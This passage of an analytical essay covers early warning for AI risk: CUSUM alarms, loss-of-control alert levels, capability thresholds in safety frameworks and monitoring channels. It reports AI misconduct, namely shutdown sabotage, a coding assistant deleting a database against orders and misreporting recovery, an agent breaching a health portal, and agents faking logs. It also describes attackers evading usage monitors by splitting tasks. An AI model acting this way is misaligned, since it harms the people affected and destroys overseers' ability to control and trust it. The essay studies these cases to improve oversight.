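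The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from week to week. Each week, it divides the probability of that week's count at the dangerous rate by its probability at the normal rate, then adds the logarithm of this likelihood ratio to a running total.

If near misses happen independently at a steady average rate *λ*, the probability of *x* of them in a week is *e*^(−*λ*) *λ*^*x* ÷ *x*!. Dividing the probability at a rate of 4 by the probability at a rate of 2 leaves *e*^(−2) × 2^*x*. The natural logarithm of this is 0.693*x* − 2, so a week with 3 or more near misses adds to the total and a week with 2 or fewer reduces it. The total after week *t* is

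*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + 0.693*x* − 2).

It starts at zero, and the company raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold, here 4.

| Week | Near misses | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 5 | +1.47 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.77 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 6 | +2.16 | 4.48 |

The alarm goes off in week four. A rule requiring 7 near misses in one week would not have fired, although the company had 18 in four weeks when it would normally expect 8.

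The "max" in the formula keeps the total from falling below zero. *Debate*, a paper on how to monitor surgeons' death rates, explains that this lets the test catch a decline quickly even after a run of good results. In the example, a normal week changes the total by −0.61 on average, so without the floor, a normal year would leave it at about −32. Near misses would then have to continue at the dangerous rate for about 41 weeks to bring the total back to zero.

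### False alarms and delay

Raising the threshold makes false alarms less frequent but delays real ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for both effects. With a threshold of *b*, the average time between false alarms is at least about *e*^*b* weeks, and the expected delay is roughly *b* divided by the average weekly gain once the danger has begun.

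With a threshold of 4, false alarms are on average at least *e*^4, or about 55, weeks apart. At the dangerous rate, the total gains an average of 0.693 × 4 − 2, or about 0.77, a week, so the delay is about 5.2 weeks. Raising the threshold to 6 increases the minimum average gap between false alarms to about 403 weeks, but increases the delay to only about 7.8 weeks. Each extra point on the threshold multiplies the minimum average gap by about 2.7 and adds about 1.3 weeks of delay.

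A rule based on a single week's count does worse in this example. An alarm set at 7 near misses in a week gives a false alarm about every 221 weeks, but takes an average of 9 weeks to fire after the rate doubles. Lowering the limit to 6 cuts the delay to under 5 weeks but produces a false alarm about every 60 weeks. The CUSUM is nearly as fast as the lower limit, and the true gap between its false alarms is several times the minimum of 55 weeks.

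*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) cites a 1986 proof that the CUSUM is exactly optimal, by a measure of worst-case delay, if the observations are independent and both the normal and the dangerous patterns are known. An AI company is unlikely to know the dangerous pattern. If the rate rises to 3 instead of 4, the average weekly gain is only 0.08 and the alarm may come much later.

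The normal rate can also change while each agent stays as safe as before. If the company doubles the number of agents it runs, it should expect 4 near misses a week, and the test will soon raise a false alarm if it still assumes the old rate. Hospitals have a similar problem with surgeons who take on the sickest patients. *Debate* describes a version of the CUSUM that scores each death or survival against that patient's expected risk. An AI company could likewise adjust the expected count for the number and difficulty of its agents' tasks.

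*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends tests of this kind for AI systems in use, but warns that data from these systems are not independent, because users adapt to a model's earlier answers and developers update the model. One faulty update might cause five near misses in an afternoon, which the formula would count as five separate pieces of evidence. Xie suggests that an alarm might lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. These responses differ greatly in cost, so under the cost-loss rule they should have different thresholds.

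The CUSUM also depends on people continuing to report. If staff get tired of filling in forms and stop recording near misses, the total will stay at zero while the danger grows. The CUSUM is also a poor choice for detecting a sudden danger. Xie and colleagues note that a test of the latest reading alone, called a Shewhart chart, has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. A company can run both, with a high limit for any single week and a CUSUM for slower changes, as long as it counts the false alarms from both.

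### Alert levels for loss of control

Many warning systems announce a level instead of a probability, as Britain does for terrorism. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed six levels for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. The levels depend on seven indicators.

| Indicator | Meaning | Example |
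|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to comply | Models behave better when they recognise a test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or working on operators | Models learn to target the 2% of users who are susceptible |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | GPT-4 tells a hired worker that it has impaired vision |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotages a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
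| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or data without approval | Unexpected network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal after training | A game-playing agent runs past the coins it was trained to collect |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour while in use | User ratings reward persuasive answers over true ones |

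The level rises as such behaviour moves from the laboratory into ordinary use and begins to do damage.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several incidents in real use, or two or more indicators in one system |
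| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrective measures fail, with harm at scale |

Levels 1 to 3 can give early warning, because they describe behaviour that may precede serious harm. Level 4 includes harm that has already occurred, and level 5 describes a disaster in progress. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the framework, explains that the ability to change course may start to break down between level 3 and level 4. Drastic measures saved for level 4 may therefore no longer work.

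Even so, level 4 can be a warning of something worse. A company that loses one database has suffered harm, but the loss may come well before a failure that affects a whole country. The scale uses one number for both the damage so far and the damage likely to follow, which is a problem because the two can differ. A near miss in which an agent almost disabled a power grid could be more worrying than a dozen deleted files, but only the files count as measurable harm.

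### One incident at two levels

The levels are hard to apply, even to the Institute for Security and Technology's own leading case. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be undone. The institute describes the event as isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. But it also finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in the event. Three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm all belong to level 4.

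The wording is unclear about whether level 4 requires every item on its list or just one. If it requires all of them, this incident does not qualify because it was not widespread. If one is enough, an incident at a single small company puts the world at level 4. The institute takes no position on the current level.

The three indicators are not independent either. They come from one incident and all assume that the assistant hid its mistake to keep people from intervening. Their definitions also overlap, since hiding an error can count as self-preservation because it avoids correction, as deception because it leaves out key information, and as scheming because it evades oversight. If the assistant was instead filling an empty table with plausible records and was wrong about recovery, as language models often are, none of the three indicators would apply. The incident would still be serious,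 but it should count as one signal.

Some indicators are also too broad to raise the estimated probability of losing control by much. The institute cites an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-written files that found security flaws in about 12% of them, and classes these flaws as goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers write insecure code too, so the flaws are only weak evidence that an AI system is pursuing the wrong goal. But because AI-written code is so common, incidents are already widespread by this definition, which meets another of the criteria for level 4.

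The institute could fix these faults by counting incidents with separate logs instead of labels, and by replacing words such as "isolated" and "widespread" with numbers over a stated period. Without a time limit, one old incident could keep the level up forever. A CUSUM, adjusted for the number of agents in use, could then show when incidents of one type have become more frequent.

Each level also needs an assigned action, so that people know what to do when the level changes. The institute left specific safeguards to later publications, but argued that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Under the cost-loss rule, a 5% probability justifies any measure that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would avert. If that loss is a national disaster, the rule easily justifies better monitoring. Whether it justifies halting AI development depends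 on how much a halt would cost and how much of the danger it would remove, which can't be determined from a single level.

### Crying wolf

The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to every warning. But they may respond less often, or more slowly, after a run of false alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue or the "cry wolf" effect. Roulston and Smith account for this by letting the share of people who respond depend on the probability threshold for issuing a warning. In their simplest version, the share equals the threshold, so 10% of people respond when the threshold is 10%, and 60% respond when it is 60%.

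If all probabilities of a wolf are equally common, the villagers' best threshold then rises from 10% to about 59%. Warnings at that level deliver about 40% of the benefit that a 10% threshold would deliver if everyone obeyed, while keeping the threshold at 10% delivers only a tenth of that full benefit. For very cheap precautions, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that public intolerance of false alarms might justify such a high threshold.

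But their assumption about how people respond is a guess, and they acknowledge the real relationship is poorly understood. The result also weakens when dangers are rare. If confident forecasts are uncommon and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, since people ignore most warnings anyway. Severe AI incidents probably resemble this case.

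Two historical cases show that the effect exists, but not how large it is. It weakened Elazar's influence in Israel in 1973 and led American analysts to drop their forecast about Laos in 1969. In both cases the audience was a small group of officials who remembered who had been wrong. Engineers who receive hundreds of automatic alerts a week may react quite differently, so neither case is a basis for estimating how much less often they would respond.

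An AI company can measure how false alerts affect its staff's response by recording how quickly they open each alert and what they do about it. It can also plant test alerts and check whether staff respond more slowly after a month with many false ones. Suppose engineers investigate 90% of alerts in a quiet month and 60% in a noisy one. With a detector that catches 80% of break-ins, they would investigate 72% of break-ins in the quiet month and 48% in the noisy one. If adding another detector raised the hit rate to 90% but kept every month noisy, they would investigate only 54%.

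Raising every threshold reduces false alarms, but it also delays simple steps such as saving the logs or pausing one agent. Software can take these steps without waking anybody, and repeated false alarms don't make it less likely to respond. The company can let software act at a low probability of an incident and call an engineer at a higher one. The alert to the engineer can include the probability. An engineer who knows that an alert has a 20% chance of being real will expect four in five such alerts to be false, and has less reason to stop trusting the system when they are.

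## Indicators of an approaching dangerous capability

Alert thresholds also work for test scores. A model that will soon be able to carry out a severe attack can usually already do parts of one, or occasionally complete a whole one. Developers look for these signs with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. A worrying score is grounds for a capability warning, but the warning is early only if it comes before the model reaches the dangerous level.

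### Alerts below the critical level

Google DeepMind (2024) published its first safety framework, a public plan for handling severe risks from its models. In it, the company promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have warning before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. A model at that level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company added safeguards.

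In the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets an alert threshold for each critical capability level. The alert should go off if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches the threshold, staff assess how close the danger is and draw up a response plan. If AI is improving so fast that the gap between the threshold and the critical level has become too small, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

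If staff decide that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level, their plan may also include "updating the alert threshold". Raising the threshold may well be right, since one that is too low produces false alarms. But the framework gives no figures for the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change corrects a mistake or avoids an inconvenient alarm. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the 2026 version's addition of lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

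Anthropic has become less specific about its tests. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The May 2025 version let the company release a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists capability thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how much notice an alert would give.

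OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is one of the few that include a number. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the threshold is crossed when the company achieves a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it could declare the threshold crossed. Google's first critical level for AI research has a similar weakness, because it applies only once people have used a model to speed up progress substantially. Early warning therefore requires alerts set well below levels like these.

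### The size of the margin

Suppose a dangerous skill doubles every 3.6 months. That is the rate that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 for the length of task that AI can complete. If a developer tests for the skill every three months, the skill grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between tests. If the developer then needs two more months to add safeguards, the skill grows by a factor of 2^(5/3.6), or about 2.6, over the full five months. The alert must therefore be set at 1 ÷ 2.6, or about 38%, of the critical level.

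In the worst case, a model scores just under 38%, too low to set off an alert. At the next test, three months later, it scores 68% and triggers one. It reaches 100% two months after that test, just as the developer finishes the safeguards.

In general, if *T* is the time between tests, *R* the time the response takes and *D* the doubling time, the alert should sit at this share of the critical level:

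2^(−(*T* + *R*) ÷ *D*).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives these results.

| Months between tests | Months to respond | Alert, as a share of the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 2 | 38% |
| 6 | 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 6 | 18% |
| 12 | 2 | 7% |

Cutting a month from either testing or the response allows a developer to set the alert about a fifth higher. A higher alert is useful because a low one flags many models that are far from dangerous. A developer that tests once a year would need to set the alert at 7%, which would trigger it so early that staff might stop taking it seriously.

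The margin also depends on the doubling time staying the same. The British estimate mentioned earlier for AI's cyberattack abilities fell from eight months to four. With an eight-month doubling time, three months between tests and a two-month response, the alert should be set at 65% of the critical level. If the doubling time then falls to four months and the developer doesn't move the alert, a model that scores just under 65% will reach the critical level in two and a half months, before the next test.

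Relevant capabilities might also change suddenly as models get larger, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its analysis. If a new model is three times as capable as its predecessor, a developer's models can go from 37% of the critical level to 111% with no alert in between. Google assesses versions of a model during development as well as the finished product, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

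### Why task length is only a stand-in

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The test had few long tasks, and METR thought the upper limit of its estimate, more than 20 hours, was probably noise.

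For some dangers, even a 50% success rate is too high a threshold. An attacker who can retry freely might be satisfied with a model that succeeds one time in ten, since 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. If a dangerous act allows only one attempt, the 80% figure would be more relevant.

METR's tasks are mostly about software. A model might get much better at long programming projects without getting better at advising someone in a laboratory, or the reverse. The 3.6-month doubling time is a reasonable guess for cyberattack capabilities, for which the British estimate is similar, but a much weaker guess for biological weapons.

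A harder problem is that developers do not express their critical levels in hours or any other unit. A model reaches Google's critical level for cyberattack when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Nobody can calculate 38% of that, so a developer has to pick something measurable to represent it, such as breaking into a defended test network that would take a skilled person 100 hours, and set the alert at 38 hours. If real attackers need only a model that can do 60-hour tasks, the alert is too high, because a model just under 38 hours would reach 60 in about 2.4 months, before the next test.

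### When scores are too low

A score can understate what a model can do. Testers may give the model too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions, a problem called under-elicitation. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently than they would in real use. Anthropic's August report also lists this as a limitation, and warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

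Bova and colleagues have modelled how biased results and too little testing delay the detection of a dangerous capability. In the margin calculation's example, if tests reveal only half of a model's real skill, the alert goes off one doubling time, or 3.6 months, late. The developer then gets at most 1.4 months' notice instead of two to five, and at worst the alert comes 1.6 months after the model became dangerous. A developer that knows its tests have this bias can correct for it by halving the alert threshold to 19%. Testing every six months instead of every three makes the alert three months later in the worst case.

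Google tries to limit under-elicitation by testing models with the extra tools and computing power that others are likely to add. However, Stelling and colleagues found that 7 of the 12 companies they studied said little or nothing about how improvements made after training affect their assessments.

Errors in testing for dangerous capabilities mostly make a model look less capable than it is. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may just need better instructions. The same error can also affect many tests at once. If one team gives a model the same inadequate tools in ten evaluations, all ten scores will be too low. A developer therefore needs indicators that do not rely on its own testers.

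### Indicators that fail differently

Safety frameworks make little use of such indicators. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on tracking changes in risk outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to get dangerous help from AI. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, partly because it considers how much its own AI research is speeding up. No company had a real process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed.

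The omission matters because the expected harm can double while the model and its test score stay the same, as in the earlier example of industrial controllers.

The SaferAI review also found that 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on giving numerical thresholds, and 7 scored that low on committing to a regular testing schedule. Without thresholds and a schedule, nobody can check whether an alert leaves enough time to respond. However, the review scored published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. It also assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite.

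In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. Five kinds of signal could supplement a developer's own tests.

| Indicator | What it adds | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trends across models | A forecast for models that do not exist yet | Progress speeds up, or the tests become too easy |
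| Trials with novices | Real people's results | The trial task is unlike the real one |
| Milestones chosen by experts | Abilities for which no good test exists | The experts share a wrong theory |
| Developers' data on AI-run research | Signs of faster progress to come | The developer controls the data |
| Misuse in the field | Proof that attackers can get the help they want | Skilled attackers stay hidden |

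Trends in measured capabilities can give early warning. In METR's November figures, the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on its harder tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about five and a half months. That is close to a trigger suggested by Sarma and colleagues, who say governments should reconsider any assumption that more powerful AI is far away when AI completes several-week software projects by itself. But they also warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the trend flattens even if their abilities are still growing.

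**Trials with novices.** Some critical levels concern how much a model helps people, and the most direct test is to give people the model and measure how much it helps. Google's level for biological and chemical weapons, for example, compares what people with low to medium resources could do with AI's help against what they could do without generative AI. In a trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both a harmless task that needs similar skills to the dangerous one. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model.

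Suppose 20 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 8 of 100 succeed without it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points, so a developer could not be sure whether the model helped a little or a lot. Larger trials are more precise but slower. If a trial takes four months and the relevant skill doubles every 3.6 months, the next model may be more than twice as capable by the time the results arrive. Novices may also use the model clumsily, so a trial with novices is weak evidence of what the model could do for an expert.

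*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) uses milestones chosen by experts as early signs, and calls them "canaries" after the birds that miners once used to detect gas.

 

In this method, experts identify which advances would have to come before a transformative one, then together draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each advance to those it would help bring about. Suppose they draw arrows from an AI's ability to recover from its own mistakes without help to its abilities to find new software flaws, move through a network and stay hidden. Recovering from mistakes would then make a good canary, or early warning sign, because it comes early and several dangerous abilities depend on it.

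The graph also lets people outside AI companies say what they are worried about before a developer has built a test for it. But, as happened to Israel in 1973, experts who all assume that an attack must pass through a certain milestone may be reassured by its absence while the danger develops in another way.

**Misuse in the field.** When criminals use AI to develop a working attack, as Google discovered in May 2026, the evidence of capability doesn't depend on how well testers instructed the model. Google uses what it learns from monitoring its released models in its assessments. Evidence of misuse comes late for the first victims, but others can still use it as a warning. A lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that a capability is absent, because the most capable attackers are also the best at avoiding notice.

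### A clock for defenders

The developer of a closed model can restrict who uses its dangerous capabilities, but this no longer contains them once an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has the same capabilities. Users can remove the open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cybersecurity.

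Defenders can treat this lag as a deadline. The plant manager in an earlier example needed 200 days, or about 6.6 months, to replace old controllers. If the manager starts on the day a developer finds that its leading closed model can break into them, the work will finish at about the time open-weight models can do the same. If the developer takes two months to tell anyone, the manager will finish about two months too late. A clearing-house that passed on such findings quickly would therefore be very useful to the plant.

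The deadline is approximate. A single strong open-weight release could shorten the lag, and criminals who get around a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

### One indicator, read from inside and outside

If AI speeds up AI research, each dangerous skill takes less time to double, which shrinks every other margin. Sarma and colleagues call the degree of this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They think developers are best placed to track it but may be reluctant to share what they find.

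Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI's ability to do AI research. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. The second condition applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

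Measuring how much AI accelerates R&D has been difficult. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions. It thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate R&D before it could do all of the work.

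In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than 2x. The company was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2x plausible.

METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its employees. They published their findings on 5 November.

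| Measure of the speed-up | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
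| Employees' own estimates of their productivity | About 12 |

Most of these figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the last figure, which comes from informal polls and interviews with users of Anthropic's most capable internal model. It is much higher than the others partly because it measures something different. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, and Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

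METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors), hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR also acknowledged that it might be overstating the speed-up. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports two of METR's reasons: the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

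In August, METR drew a different conclusion from this evidence than Anthropic did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

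Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The two readings therefore differ less than they seem to. METR was mostly asking whether progress had already doubled, while Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in its policy. That word makes the threshold more useful for early warning, since the company need not wait for a year of data, but harder for outsiders to check, because only Anthropic knows what it expects.

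A separate alert at a lower level, such as 1.5, would have avoided much of the argument. Anthropic's private estimate was well past 1.5 by August, so nobody would have had to decide whether 1.97 counts as 2. The company acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

METR's assessment and Anthropic's are not independent signals, because both relied on the same benchmark scores and the same employees. Anthropic did not pay METR, which removes one source of shared error. METR can correct a mistake in how Anthropic interpreted its data, but would probably repeat a mistake in the data itself. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so others cannot easily make a third assessment.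 Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which would add to the danger METR was warning about.

Outsiders can track released models without anyone's permission, but from those models alone they would have learned of the acceleration later. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model. The steeper trend became clear only with the internal models, three of which had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased when METR published its report.

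## Indicators of harm that has begun

To find out whether a model is already doing harm, people need evidence from where it is used, such as server logs, users' conversations and reports from people it has affected, because benchmarks and risk reports show only what a model could do. Evidence from use can support an event warning, but some of it arrives months after the damage.

The table compares seven channels, roughly from fastest to slowest. The delays are estimates of how long after an event someone could recognise it as harmful.

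| Channel | What it can see | Usual delay | Who holds the data | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and system logs | Connections, logins, changed files | Seconds with an automatic alert, months without | The AI developer and the owner of the target | Records nobody reads, and harm that looks like ordinary traffic |
| Usage monitoring | Requests to a model and its answers | Minutes to weeks | The company running the model | Other companies' models and downloaded ones |
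| Staff and whistleblowers | Ignored alarms, skipped tests | Days to years | Employees and contractors | Whatever people are afraid to report |
| Near-miss reports | Failures that a safeguard or luck made harmless | Days to months | Staff and users | Near misses that nobody noticed or wrote down |
| Victims and security firms | Damage and intruders' tools | Hours to months | The victim and its advisers | Which AI model was responsible, if any |
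| News-based databases | Events that journalists covered | Days after publication, often months after the event | International bodies and volunteers | Anything that stayed out of the news |
| Legally required notices | Events that fit a legal definition | Up to 15 days after the developer discovers them | Regulators | Most near misses, and anything undiscovered |

### Logs and the Medicare breach

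A server can record an intruder's connection within a second, and software can raise an alert almost as quickly, but only if someone has configured it to detect that kind of activity. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed for 54 days.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then tried the Medicare portal and gained access between about 4 am and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found the breach in August by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

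Even a filter that wrongly flags only one harmless run in a million will produce 1,000 false alarms to review for every billion runs. A narrower rule that raises an alert when any agent writes files to an outside government server would probably have caught this agent, because it created a small test file on the portal's server.

Once OpenAI's email arrived, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, needed several days to establish what had happened.

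| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails the agency's public mailbox for security tips |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in their daily check |
| 14 September | After a weekend, they start testing whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, rate its impact as "low", tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and take the portal offline |
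| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |

AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that, until that briefing, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done.

The delay mattered even though OpenAI found no sign that its agent had opened patient records. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI knew about it for at least the last 34. Anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI's email came very late as a warning about its own agent, but it could still protect the portal from any later intruder.

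Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting someone outside the company go on what OpenAI calls the "Slow Track". Delaying publication is reasonable in these cases, because announcing a flaw before the owner has fixed it would help attackers, but that doesn't justify delaying a private message to the owner.

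Logs can also be false. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A log that an agent cannot edit, such as one kept by separate network equipment, is therefore better evidence than the agent's own record.

### What usage monitoring catches

A company that runs a model can scan what users ask and what the model answers. Software usually does the first pass, and people review what it flags. AI developers publish threat reports that describe some of the misuse they find.

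In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group that it believed was working for the Chinese state. Anthropic had detected suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code, in mid-September. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few.

Each of those organisations could see only the attack on its own network, while Anthropic could see one group working through a list of targets. Usage monitoring is therefore unusually good at connecting attacks on different victims. It can also catch an attack while it is being prepared, before victims have anything to notice. In this case, the group had already entered a few organisations' networks before monitoring detected it.

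The group had disguised its work by splitting it into small tasks that each looked harmless, and by telling the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its clients' defences. Genuine security testers make many of the same requests, so one such request has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A monitor that judges requests one at a time would therefore have little evidence of misuse. It would work better if it judged everything an account does over several days.

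Even that fails if the attacker uses several companies' models. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI could read the prompts but could not see the finished videos on the other company's service.

Suppose an attacker splits the work evenly among three providers, and each provider sees a signal that is three times as likely from an attacker as from an honest user. If 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, each provider will estimate only a 0.3% probability that this user is one. If the three pooled their signals, and the signals were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 27 and the probability 2.6%. That might justify a closer look at the account, which no provider would have had reason to take on its own.

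If an attacker runs a downloaded model, the model's developer doesn't receive the requests and can't scan them. Fewer cases in threat reports could therefore mean that misuse is declining, or that it has moved to models that nobody monitors.

Monitoring designed for customers may also fail to cover a developer's own agents. The agent in the Medicare breach was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security.

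### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account, banned it and considered telling the police. They decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government. In February 2026 the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI told the police about the account only after the shooting.

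The monitoring identified a dangerous person months ahead. If there was a failure, it was in the threshold for the next step, "credible and imminent planning". Meeting that threshold requires something close to a complete event warning, and few people tell a chatbot the target, weapon and date of an attack they are planning.

Banning the account also made later warnings less likely, because OpenAI could no longer see what the account's owner wrote there. She had a second account, but OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to connect it to her. The company discovered the second account only after the police released her name.

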